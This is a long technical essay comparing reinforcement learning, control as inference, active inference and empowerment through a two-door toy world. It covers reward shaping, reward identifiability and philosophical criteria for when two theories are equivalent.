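# When formal equivalences between agent frameworks constrain behaviour and when they only relabel it

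## Four ways of describing an agent, and the claims that they are the same

In artificial intelligence, control engineering and theoretical neuroscience, an agent is a system, such as a chess program, a robot arm or a foraging animal, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Reinforcement learning describes an agent as maximising a numerical reward. Control as inference describes it as assuming that it will succeed and inferring which actions are probable given that success. Active inference, which came from neuroscience, describes it as acting so that its observations match what it expected to observe. Work on curiosity and empowerment describes it as seeking information about the world, or influence over it. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have derived equations that link these descriptions, and some have concluded that they are one theory in different notations.

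We can compare the four descriptions in a small world with two doors. The left door opens onto a pantry with bread, no window and no other exit. The right door opens onto a bare hall with four other exits and a window that shows whether the yard gate is open. The agent has to pick a door.

### Maximising reward

The state, s, is whatever the agent's next situation depends on, and the action, a, is what it does there. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, π(a | s). An agent that always opens the left door has π(left | start) = 1. A reward, r(s, a), attaches a number to doing a in s. Let opening the pantry door earn 1 and opening the hall door earn 0. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, gives the usual goal, which is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards:

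J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows π. A policy that opens the left door with probability x scores x, so the highest-scoring policy always opens the left door.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the full description of such a task: the states, the actions, the rewards, and the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in s′ after doing a in s. "Markov" means that nothing before the current state affects those chances. The agent can see the state. The standard way to solve an MDP is to give every state a value V, the reward that an optimal agent can still expect from there, and to tie the values together with the Bellman equation:

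V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ] }

The value of a state is the largest sum the agent can get from the immediate reward and the value of the next state. In tasks with no natural end, a discount factor also shrinks later rewards to keep the sum finite. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) restates the result that discounted tasks have at least one optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

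Now suppose the doors have no labels and the pantry is equally likely to be behind either one. The agent can sniff once at the left door, where it smells bread with probability 0.8 if the pantry is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. This is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent can't see the state s but receives an observation o with probability p(o | s). The agent has to act on a belief, which is a probability distribution over states. If it smells bread, Bayes' rule raises its belief that the pantry is on the left from 0.5 to 0.8, so the left door is now worth 0.8 and the right door 0.2.

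### Inferring actions from assumed success

Put the labels back. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds to the model an invented yes-or-no variable, O, the optimality variable. Its probability of being "yes" is proportional to exp(r(s, a)), so better actions make "yes" likelier. One then supposes that O came out "yes" and asks which action the agent probably took. For a single choice:

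p(a | s, O = yes) ∝ p(a | s) · exp( r(s, a) )

Here p(a | s) is the prior probability of the action, before conditioning on success. If the prior gives both doors equal probability, the agent chooses the left door with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. It enters the hall without bread the other 27% of the time, which a strict maximiser would never do.

The gap comes from a second quantity in the objective. The entropy of a policy is

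H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

which is the average of minus the log probability and measures how spread out the choices are. It is zero for an agent that always goes left and ln 2, about 0.69, for one that tosses a coin. Levine's construction corresponds to maximising reward plus entropy. On that score, always going left earns 1, the coin-tosser earns 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19, and the 73% policy earns 1.31, which no other policy beats. If the pantry paid 10 instead of 1, the inferred probability of going left would rise to 99.995%, and as rewards grow without limit the ordinary maximiser comes back. Researchers usually express the same adjustment as a temperature, a number by which they divide rewards before exponentiating. A low temperature makes the agent respond sharply to small differences in reward.

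### Fulfilling a preference prior

An active inference agent carries a generative model, p(o, s), which gives the joint probability of observations and the hidden states behind them. Two formulas come before anything else in this theory. The KL divergence compares two distributions:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln[ q(x) / p(x) ]

It is the expected log ratio of q to p when x comes from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Variational free energy applies it to perception. Let q(s) be the agent's current belief about the hidden state. Then, in a form that de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, sets out among several others,

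F[q] = Σ q(s) ln[ q(s) / p(o, s) ] = −ln p(o) + D( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) )

The term −ln p(o) is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the observation has a low probability under the model. The divergence measures how far the agent's belief is from the one Bayes' rule would produce. A divergence is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise, and an agent that lowers F by adjusting q moves towards the correct belief. With the unlabelled doors, a smell of bread has probability 0.5, so its surprise is 0.69. An agent that ignores the smell and stays at even odds has F = 0.92. Moving to the belief of 0.8 lowers F to 0.69, its minimum.

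So far this is a theory of perception. Goals enter through a bias in the model. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) contrasts reinforcement learning agents, which seek a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with active inference agents, which seek to maximise the evidence for their own model. That model may be biased towards favourable states of affairs through a preference prior, a distribution C(o) over outcomes that encodes the agent's goals. For the labelled doors, let C give 0.8 to seeing bread and 0.1 to each of the two views from the hall window, gate open and gate shut. Bread then has a surprise of −ln 0.8 = 0.22, and each view from the hall has a surprise of 2.30. An agent that acts to avoid surprise therefore goes left, without any reward in the calculation.

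### Seeking information or influence

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known, and two unrelated variables have a mutual information of zero. Before the sniff, the entropy of the pantry's position is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). After the sniff, 0.50 nats remain, whatever the result. The mutual information between the sniff's result and the pantry's position is therefore 0.19 nats. This is also the sniff's information gain, the expected KL divergence from the belief before the observation to the belief after it.

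In the labelled-doors example, suppose the agent has no idea whether the yard gate is open. It would learn the answer from the hall window, a gain of 0.69 nats, and nothing from the pantry, so an agent that cared only about information would go right.

Active inference puts preference and information into one score, the expected free energy. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, give a one-step version that comes to

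G(a) = −E[ ln C(o) ] − I(s; o | a)

with s and o now standing for the state and observation that will follow the action. A low G is good. The pantry scores 0.22 and the hall 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61. The same quantity also equals a divergence between predicted and preferred observations plus the average entropy of observations given the state, two terms that the literature calls risk and ambiguity. Sweeney and colleagues describe the minimising of G as a modelling postulate about how the agent decides, on a par with the postulate in decision theory that agents maximise expected utility. Their agent does not simply take the lower score. It draws its action from

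π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp( −γ G(a) )

where π₀ holds its habits and γ, the precision, works as an inverse temperature. With even habits and γ = 1 it goes left 80% of the time. Flatten the preference prior to 0.4 for bread and 0.3 for each view of the gate, and it goes right 60% of the time.

Empowerment is about influence. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined it as the largest amount of information that an agent could send from its own actions to its own later sensor reading. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write it with states in place of sensor readings:

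Emp(s) = max over ω of I(a; s′ | s)

Here a is a sequence of actions, s′ is the state it leads to, and ω is a trial distribution over sequences, which the agent adjusts to maximise the mutual information. Suppose each sequence is one step long and the agent has four moves in either room. In the pantry all four leave it where it was, so its empowerment there is zero. In the hall each move takes it through a different exit, so its empowerment is ln 4 = 1.39 nats, or two bits. If two of the exits led to the same place, this would drop to ln 3, because empowerment depends on the results an agent can tell apart, not on how many moves it has. Mohamed and Rezende add that the agent uses ω only to measure a state's empowerment. It acts by planning towards states with high empowerment, so it opens the right-hand door whether or not there is bread.

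### The claims of sameness

Klyubin and colleagues looked for a single goal that could stand in for many seemingly unrelated ones. They argued that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person each give their owner more options, much as a good Othello player tries to keep many moves available. They proposed empowerment as a utility function for any creature with sensors and actuators, and hypothesized that something like it helps individuals survive and makes evolution's search easier.

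A separate line of work tied choosing to estimating. Rudolf Kalman, in the paper that introduced the filter named after him, had noticed that the equations for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements mirror those for steering a system at least cost. That held for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, and for decades it resisted extension. Todorov (2008), in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, replaced it with a relation that reaches further:

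p(future measurements | state x) ∝ exp( −v(x) )

where v(x) is the cost that an optimal controller still expects to pay from x. The relation requires the cost to have a particular shape: a charge for being in a state, plus the KL divergence between the transitions that the controller brings about and those that would occur if it did nothing. Say that an idle agent drifts through either door with even odds and that the hall costs 1 more than the pantry. Todorov's optimal controller then ends up in the pantry 73% of the time, the figure that control as inference gave. But Todorov was explicit that control is the larger class of problem, and that only some control problems have a twin in estimation.

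*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) proposed replacing reward with prior expectations. Its abstract questions the need for reinforcement learning or control theory at all and says that "we do not need to invoke the notion of reward, value or utility". The paper used the mountain-car problem as its demonstration, in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly must first back up the opposite slope. The experimenters altered the simulated forces so that the car always ended at the hilltop, let the agent watch 16 trials of this, then restored the ordinary forces and let it act to make its sensations fit what it had learned to expect. The car backed up, gathered speed and climbed the hill. The agent needed no reward signal, though the experimenters had chosen the hilltop as its destination. *What is value* (2012) extended the approach to MDPs and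 POMDPs, with prior beliefs in place of cost functions.

Levine claims less novelty for his 2018 tutorial. He traces the link between control and inference through Todorov's duality, Ziebart's maximum entropy reinforcement learning, Kappen's KL control and Toussaint's stochastic optimal control, and finds the same basic framework under all of them. Inference is equivalent to maximising reward plus entropy, not reward alone. The equivalence is exact when actions have certain outcomes, but when outcomes are random, preserving it requires variational inference, an approximate method. Like Todorov, Levine mainly wants to use the equivalence to apply algorithms built for one kind of problem to the other.

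Later claims are broader. Sweeney and colleagues relate expected free energy to six frameworks, including Bayesian decision theory, optimal control and reinforcement learning, though each match keeps only some of the terms in G. De Vries argues that one free-energy objective can cover perception, learning, planning and control in robots, but offers no benchmark comparisons. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) cites studies in which active inference agents often perform about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard tests, but notes that most practical active inference agents still depend on a learned model of the world.

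The broadest construction also shows most plainly what can go wrong. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, derive several of these links from a common set of conditions, and one of the links offsets a change in beliefs with a change in desires. Suppose an agent has just smelled bread at the unlabelled left door. It gives the bread a probability of 0.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right, and values it at 1. We can construct a second agent by multiplying the probability of each outcome by one plus its worth, rescaling so that the probabilities for each door sum to one, and dividing each worth by one plus itself. The second agent values bread at only 0.5 but expects to find it with probability 0.89 if it opens the left door and 0.33 if it opens the right. Its beliefs are peculiar, since there is only one pantry and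 it must think that the bread's position depends partly on which door it opens. Yet it ranks the doors exactly as the first agent does, and would do so for any other set of options put through the same conversion, so no record of their choices could tell the two apart.

Suppose we watch an agent at the labelled doors for a long time and find that it goes left 73% of the time. Control as inference fits this behaviour with a reward difference of 1. Active inference also fits, with a precision of 1 and even habits, if the preference prior gives bread a probability of 0.73. Strict maximisation does not fit if bread is worth anything, but it does fit if the two doors are worth the same, because then every policy is optimal. So besides knowing whether two of these descriptions share an equation, we need to know which behaviour each identity rules out once the reward, the prior and the temperature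 are fixed.

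## When an equivalence tells you something about behaviour

To see why control as inference and active inference both fit a share of 73%, call the two options A and B and write down the choice rule that the two theories have in common:

ln[ P(A) / P(B) ] = ln[ p₀(A) / p₀(B) ] + β ( r(A) − r(B) )

Here p₀ is the prior, which gives the agent's choices when the rewards are equal, and β is the inverse temperature. (In active inference, minus the expected free energy replaces r, and precision replaces β.) A share of 73% makes the left side equal to 1, but one equation can't determine three unknowns. With an even prior, A could be worth 1 more than B if β = 1, or 0.5 more if β = 2. The rewards could also be equal, and the agent could have a habit of picking A, with a log prior ratio of 1.

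The experimenter has to change the task, because watching the same choice ten thousand more times would only measure the 73% more precisely. Suppose every payoff doubles, and the agent's rewards double with them. An agent with an even prior moves to log odds of 2 and picks A 88% of the time. The agent with the habit stays at 73%, because its rewards for the two options were equal and are still equal after doubling. To separate the other two accounts, the experimenter can go back to the original payoffs and add a bonus worth 0.5 to A.

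| Account of the agent | Original task | All payoffs doubled | Bonus of 0.5 on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward difference 1, β = 1, even prior | 73% | 88% | 82% |
| Reward difference 0.5, β = 2, even prior | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| Equal rewards, β = 1, log prior ratio 1 | 73% | 73% | 82% |

The bonus helps only if "0.5" has a meaning apart from the agent's choices, such as half a loaf. If the experimenter infers the reward scale from the choices themselves, halving every reward and doubling β never changes a prediction, so the first two rows are the same hypothesis. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for observers who infer an agent's reward from its policy. An observer who assumes the wrong temperature recovers the right reward multiplied by a positive constant, and so still ranks policies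 correctly. For the noisy choice rules they analyse, a wrong temperature is the only mistake about the rule that always preserves the ranking.

Three conditions are enough to solve for the three unknowns, so a fourth can prove the rule wrong. If the first row is correct and the experimenter triples the payoffs, the agent has to pick A 95% of the time. If it picks A 80% of the time, no setting of the prior, reward and temperature will make the rule fit the agent's choices.

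We can apply the same test to any claimed equivalence. We fit the free choices on one task, keep them fixed, and check which behaviour they rule out on another. If two theories agree on the new task only after we refit one of them, their agreement on the first task was not informative.

### Four grades of sameness

The weakest grade of equivalence is relabelling, a translation that works for any behaviour. Take a policy π that gives every action some positive probability, and set the reward to r(s, a) = ln π(a | s). With a uniform prior and a temperature of 1, control as inference then returns exactly π. This method excludes only policies that never take some action, and it can approximate those arbitrarily closely. The complete class theorem in statistics, which matches reasonable decision rules with priors and losses, may also only relabel behaviour. The same concern applies to the agent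 built by Rosas and colleagues that offsets its odd beliefs with odd desires, if its maker can rebuild the beliefs for every new set of options.

A shared optimum is a stronger relation, in which two descriptions have the same best policy under explicit, checkable conditions. An agent that has finished learning and made no mistakes must follow that policy, but the equivalence doesn't determine how long the agent takes to learn it or how the agent behaves before then.

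Two agents have shared learning if they choose actions with the same probabilities at every stage of learning. Neither agent can then reach the goal sooner on average, or explore a room that the other neglects.

Agents with a shared response also behave alike after the environment changes. Agents can learn identically without having a shared response. For example, if one has learned to go left and the other has learned to go to the bread, they open the same door every day until somebody swaps the rooms, and then they open different doors. Conversely, two agents may agree about the best policy in every environment but learn at very different speeds, so the grades can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest.

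*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalises such comparisons. For each kind of data that a reward could produce, it groups together all the rewards that would produce the same data. If one kind of data yields finer groups than another, it reveals more about the reward. For example, if a judge always prefers the better of two options, the choices reveal only their order. When the judge errs at random, small differences lead to more errors, so the error rate also reveals the size of the difference. Inferring the size requires unlimited data and errors that have exactly the exponential form in the choice rule above.

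### Rewards that cannot change the best policy

Reward shaping is an example of an identity that constrains behaviour. Trainers often add rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, and this can go badly wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen 2016), a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, gives a toy version of the problem. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the trainer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 on every round trip and does better by never reaching the goal.

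Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy was to give each state a potential Φ(s), a number that works like height on a hill, and to pay the agent for changes in it:

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the toy case the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step back now costs 4, and a round trip loses 2, exactly as it did before the trainer interfered.

The proof takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the reward that an agent can expect if it does a in s and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

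Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γ Φ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + F(s, s′) + γ max over a′ of { Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) } ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. It also lowers the value of any fixed policy by Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy remains as close to optimal as it was before.

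Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, restated in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), that no other added reward preserves the set of optimal policies under arbitrary transition probabilities. Other additions can still preserve it under particular ones. In the two-door world, a trainer could subtract 5 from the agent's reward for opening the right-hand door, and it would still go left to the bread. If the rooms were swapped, though, the penalty would keep it away from the bread. A potential can't have this effect, because it doesn't depend on the action. The shaped and original rewards therefore share their optimal policies whatever the transitions are, and a trainer should avoid other additions if the transitions might change. *Calculus on MDPs* extends the converse to trainers who already know certain things about the transitions.

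The theorem's conditions are easy to break. The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, and the γ in the shaping reward has to match the agent's discount factor. If there is no discounting, the agent also has to reach an end with probability 1. Suppose an agent can finish at once for a reward of 0, or first take a detour with a reward of −1. The trainer gives the detour a potential of 10 and shapes with γ = 0.9, so the agent gains an extra 9 on entering it and loses 10 on leaving. To an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth −1 + 9 − 9 = −1, the same as without shaping. To one with a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth −1 + 9 − 5 = 3, so this agent takes it. A large potential can cause the same problem even when the two discount factors are close. If the trainer shapes with 0.9 and the agent uses 0.89, a potential of 1,000 makes the detour worth 9.

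### Two learners that never diverge

A theorem about optimal policies leaves out the learning, which was the reason for shaping in the first place. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, filled this gap for agents that keep a table of estimates of Q(s, a). After each step, such an agent moves the relevant entry a fraction of the way towards what it has just experienced. The size and direction of the correction depend on an error:

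δ = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose one of these learners starts with some table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward, while another starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s and receives no shaping reward. Wiewiora proves that their errors are the same on the same experience. For example, let γ = 0.9, let the potential be 1 in the current state and 2 in the next, let Q₀ be zero everywhere, and let the move earn no reward from the environment. The shaped learner receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so its error is 0.8. The other learner's entry for the move is 1 and its target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so its error is also 0.8. Both learners raise their entry by the same amount, so the gap between the entries stays at 1 and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

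Equal corrections lead to equal behaviour if the agent chooses only by the differences between its estimates. Wiewiora calls such a policy advantage-based. Nearly all the usual choice rules qualify, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, taking it except for an occasional random move, and choosing with exponential probabilities as in the rule for A and B. A rule that picks actions in proportion to their estimates does not qualify. With estimates of 1 and 2, it takes the better action 67% of the time, but only 56% of the time after a potential of 3 raises the estimates to 4 and 5. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) notes that later proofs about shaping need the same condition.

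*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence "unrealistically strict", because the two learners need the same sequence of samples. This requirement is less restrictive than it sounds for tabular learners with an advantage-based policy. The two learners have the same choice probabilities at the first step, so they are equally likely to have any given first experience. After that experience they again have the same choice probabilities, and the same reasoning applies at every later step, so they are equally likely to have any given sequence of experiences. This holds even if the environment's transitions change during learning. The learners' behaviour would differ if the discount factor changed and the shaping reward still used the old one.

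Requiring a table of values is a bigger restriction. Wiewiora leaves open what happens with continuous states, where an agent has to approximate its values and may be unable to represent the potential as a starting point. Shaping might then help in ways that choosing initial values can't. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* also cites a proof that some forms of shaping speed up learners that build a model of their environment.

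Initial values strongly affect how fast an agent finds a goal. If they are too low, the search can take time exponential in the number of states and actions, while optimistic values keep it polynomial in deterministic environments. Because of the equivalence, a trainer who chooses a bad potential can slow learning severely without changing the agent's best policy.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) set Φ to the optimal value function on a 25-by-25 grid and found that the benefit depended on the initial action values in the agent's table. Klassen points out that this choice of Φ makes the optimal value zero in every state, which ought to make learning easy. But the right action is then worth exactly zero, so if every entry starts at zero, trying that action changes nothing and the agent can't tell it from actions it has never tried.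 Starting the entries slightly below zero fixes this, because the first success raises the right action's value above the others.

### Changing the environment

Skalse and Abate prove that, without further assumptions about the reward, knowing an agent's complete and exact policy in one environment does not guarantee any accuracy in predicting its behaviour in another.

A lever lights a red lamp or a green one with even odds. One agent gets a reward of 1 from either colour. Another gets 101 from red and −99 from green. Both value a pull at 1 on average, so they behave identically. If the lever instead lights red 90% of the time, a pull is still worth 1 to the first agent but 81 to the second. If the alternative to pulling is worth 10 to both, only the second agent now prefers to pull.

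Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how much their rankings of policies differ. Two rewards that lead to the same policy under the old transitions can be at the maximum distance of 1 under the new ones, even if the transitions changed only slightly and in a single state. The same is true of a change in discount factor, as in the detour example, provided that the agent's actions affect where it ends up. Both results hold for perfect maximisers and for agents that choose with exponential noise.

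These are worst cases, and they rely on rewards that would be implausible for an actual lever. Skalse and colleagues note that the trick with the lamps is impossible if the reward depends only on the current state and action. Observers can also narrow down the reward by combining behaviour from several environments. So a theory of agents is more informative if its proponents restrict the possible rewards in advance, or fit one reward to several environments at once, than if they fit a reward to a single task, even perfectly.

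### When two theories are the same theory

*Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) reviews a decades-long debate among philosophers of physics about a similar problem. For example, Newton described motion with forces and Lagrange with a function related to energy, but in standard cases both methods give the same motions. Most philosophers regard agreement on every measurement as necessary for two theories to be equivalent, and some in the early and middle twentieth century thought it was enough.

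Clark Glymour set a stricter condition. He held that two theories are equivalent only if we can turn each model of one into a unique model of the other, and back again. A model here is a full description of a situation that the theory allows. His example was Newtonian gravity. In the standard theory, a gravitational field accelerates bodies. In a geometrical version there is no such field, and bodies follow the straightest available paths through a curved spacetime. Both versions predict the same trajectories, but several different fields correspond to one curved spacetime. Because there is no unique way back from the spacetime to a field, Glymour concluded that the theories are not equivalent.

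Weatherall replied that the same reasoning would make the field and potential formulations of electromagnetism two different theories. Physicists don't regard them as rivals. Many potentials correspond to one field, and physicists treat all of those potentials as describing the same situation. Weatherall therefore proposed that the translation only has to be unique up to such identifications, and used category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to make this precise.

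Rewards and policies have the same many-to-one relation, since every shaped version of a reward leads to the same best policy. *Calculus on MDPs* takes the parallel with physics literally, treating shaping as a gradient and choosing one reward with zero divergence to represent each family. If a reward is only a summary of behaviour, the members of a family are all the same reward. If it is a signal that can be read inside the agent, they are different rewards, and an engineer could find out which one the agent has.

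A criterion for matching two theories can also be too weak. Halvorson (2011), in *What scientific theories could not be*, criticises the view that a theory is just its collection of models. He constructs two theories in elementary logic. One has infinitely many basic sentences and no axioms, and in the other, one sentence implies all the rest. The theories have equally many models, so we can pair their models one to one, yet no translation of the sentences makes the theories equivalent. But requiring paired models to have identical internal structure would be too strict, because it would separate Heisenberg's matrix mechanics from Schrödinger's wave mechanics, which physicists regard as equivalent. Halvorson's objection also applies to a pairing of every policy with some prior, because the pairing's existence shows only that there are enough priors to pair with the policies.

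Categorical equivalence has faced the same complaint. Laurenz Hudetz worried that one could make a collection of structureless points equivalent to a real physical theory by choosing suitable maps between the points. Weatherall himself, in *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018), concluded that the criterion is plausibly necessary but not sufficient. *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology* (2024) suggests applying it twice, once to everything that each theory can describe and once to everything that its laws allow. The second test is the useful one for theories of agents, because two theories may both describe every conceivable policy but make different predictions about which policies an agent with a given reward will follow.

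### What a unification has to do

People who claim that several agent theories are one usually also claim that the unified theory explains more. In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Kitcher argued that explaining means unifying, that is, deriving many facts from few patterns of argument. The obvious danger is a pattern that can derive anything, such as "God willed that X, therefore X". Kitcher called this spurious unification, and proposed excluding patterns that would yield any conclusion if one changed what may go in the blanks. "The agent did X because its prior favoured X" looks very much like such a pattern.

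A pattern can satisfy Kitcher's rule and still explain nothing. One could restrict the blanks to facts that science already accepts and then derive each fact from itself, and the pattern could no longer deliver just any conclusion. The rule also needs an independent way to find out what goes in the blank. For an agent's prior, a measurement on a different task would do.

Litwin and Miłkowski (2020), in *Unification by Fiat*, set four demands for a unifying theory of the mind. It should be simple and general enough to cover all the relevant phenomena. It should be homogeneous, rather than a bundle of separate claims that no single fact could count against together. It should also be systematic, with an organised body of principles that covers, for instance, the different stages of processing. Predictive processing, a close relative of active inference, holds that the brain constantly predicts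 its sensory input and works to reduce the errors. Litwin and Miłkowski conclude that it currently fails to meet their demands.

Much of Litwin and Miłkowski's case concerns precision, which in this theory is the inverse of the variance of a signal or a prior. Researchers have equated it with attention, confidence, trust and the salience of a mother's face. Litwin and Miłkowski object that an explanation can't distinguish these phenomena unless it specifies which signals become more precise, and where. They also examine Michiel van Elk and André Aleman's predictive account of religion, which attributes visions to imprecise low-level predictions and mystical experiences to imprecise signals from the body. Van Elk and Aleman cite brain studies that are "broadly compatible" with their account. Litwin and Miłkowski consider this re-description, because evidence supports a model only if the model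 fits it better than rival models do. They developed their criticism about testability further in 2022.

Litwin and Miłkowski are less critical of predictive models of schizophrenia. These models break one of the theory's rules, that only neighbouring levels of the brain's hierarchy exchange signals. But they make definite predictions, and researchers called for revisions when the data contradicted them. Litwin and Miłkowski call this approach an exception, but they rely on selected examples rather than a count of the literature, so it's hard to know how rare it is.

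Poth (2022), in *Schema-Centred Unity and Process-Centred Pluralism of the Predictive Mind*, agrees that the unity is limited. Poth borrows David Danks's distinction between theories that share a schema, which is an abstract form of description, and theories that share a process, in which the same parts do the same things across many tasks. Versions of predictive processing share a schema, but a review by Michael Spratling found five different algorithms among them. All reduce prediction error, but some compute the error by subtraction and others by division. In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's model, predictions travel down the hierarchy and errors travel up, while in Spratling's own model it is the other way round. Poth thinks this variety is healthy and the schema is worth having because it helps researchers come up with hypotheses to test. That is a reasonable defence, but a successful test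 then supports the specific hypothesis rather than the schema. Two agents with the same objective can use different algorithms and so make different choices while they learn.

### Borrowing algorithms

Weatherall's review repeats an old example in which the mathematics of Brownian motion describes both a grain of pollen drifting in water and the movements of share prices. Replacing "position" with "price" turns one theory into the other. They are clearly different theories, but solving a problem about pollen also solves the corresponding problem about share prices.

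Kalman's duality between tracking and steering is a more useful case. Suppose a Kalman filter tracks a temperature that drifts at random, with variance c per step, and its thermometer adds noise with variance d. Let P be the variance of the forecast error just before a reading. From one reading to the next it changes as follows:

P_next = P + c − P² / (P + d)

Engineers call the steering half linear-quadratic control. Say a controller has to keep a cart near a mark, and at each step it pays c times the square of the cart's distance from the mark and d times the square of its push, which moves the cart by that amount. The least it can expect to pay from a distance x is S·x². With one more step to go, S changes as follows:

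S_earlier = S + c − S² / (S + d)

The filter and the controller use the same formula, but the filter runs it forwards in time and the controller runs it backwards. With c = d = 1, both P and S settle at 1.618. The filter then moves its estimate 62% of the way towards each new reading, and the controller removes 62% of the cart's displacement at each step. In problems with many variables, matrices replace the numbers, and the matrix that describes the motors in the control problem is the transpose of the matrix that describes the sensors in the filtering problem. An engineer can use a reliable program for one problem to solve the other, and can carry over proofs that the answer settles.

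The duality puts almost no constraint on behaviour. In the filter, c and d are the sizes of two kinds of noise, while in the controller they are the penalties on distance and effort. A particular animal or robot need not have the same values for both. If a person's hand removes 62% of an error at each step, their estimate of where the hand is might still move 10% or 90% of the way towards what they see at each glance, depending on how good their eyesight is.

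That is no objection to using the duality to write software. We can judge that use by whether the borrowed algorithm solves problems faster, or solves problems that engineers couldn't solve before, and studies of the human hand aren't relevant to either. We can judge the algorithms that came out of Todorov's and Levine's identities in the same way, even where those identities exclude no behaviour.

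## Writing rewards as prior beliefs

An active inference agent has a preference prior where a reinforcement learning agent has a reward, and one line of algebra turns either into the other. Take a reward r(o) for each outcome o and set

C(o) = exp( β r(o) ) / Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

ln C(o) = β r(o) − ln Z

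The log preference is the reward multiplied by β, plus a constant. Conversely, we can call the logarithm of any preference prior a reward. Sweeney and colleagues define utility this way, and *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula to connect the two theories.

Suppose cake is worth 2, bread 1 and an empty plate 0. With β = 1, the preference prior gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With β = 2, it gives them 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding 5 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and Z by the same factor. The log preferences keep the order and relative spacing of the rewards, so the one for bread lies halfway between the other two at any β. An agent that maximises expected log preference is therefore indifferent between bread and a coin toss for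 cake or an empty plate, just like an agent that maximises expected reward. None of its choices depend on β or the added constant, so a modeller can set both freely.

The constant is harmless only if all plans last equally long. Log probabilities are never positive, so a further step can never raise the total. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every minute it stays at a table and can end the episode whenever it likes, so it does best to stay. If we replace the reward of 1 with the log of a preference of 0.73, every minute at the table scores −0.31, and the agent does best to leave at once. Da Costa and colleagues avoid this by giving every plan the same number of steps.

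### How the mountain car got its goal

A prior can also contain much more than a reward, as a 2009 mountain-car demonstration shows. Friston and colleagues began with a desired distribution, a bell curve centred on the parking place at the hilltop. They then added an artificial force to the landscape. The force depended on the car's position and speed, and an optimiser adjusted it until the car's long-run distribution came close to the desired one. In the altered landscape, a car at the bottom first rolls away from the goal and up the opposite slope.

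During the 16 trials in which the agent could only watch, random pushes exposed it to more of the terrain. It had the correct form of the equations of motion from the start and only had to estimate their parameters. Its estimates ended up roughly equal to the values the optimiser had found. Back in the ordinary landscape, it used its engine to supply the missing force, even in a simulated wind.

So the agent had learned the route to the hilltop, including the run-up, as well as the destination. A reinforcement learning agent usually receives only a reward for reaching the top and has to discover that it must drive away from it first. Friston and colleagues say they solved the problem in "a handful of trials", but that count omits the optimiser's work, so we can't fairly compare it with the number of trials a reinforcement learner needs.

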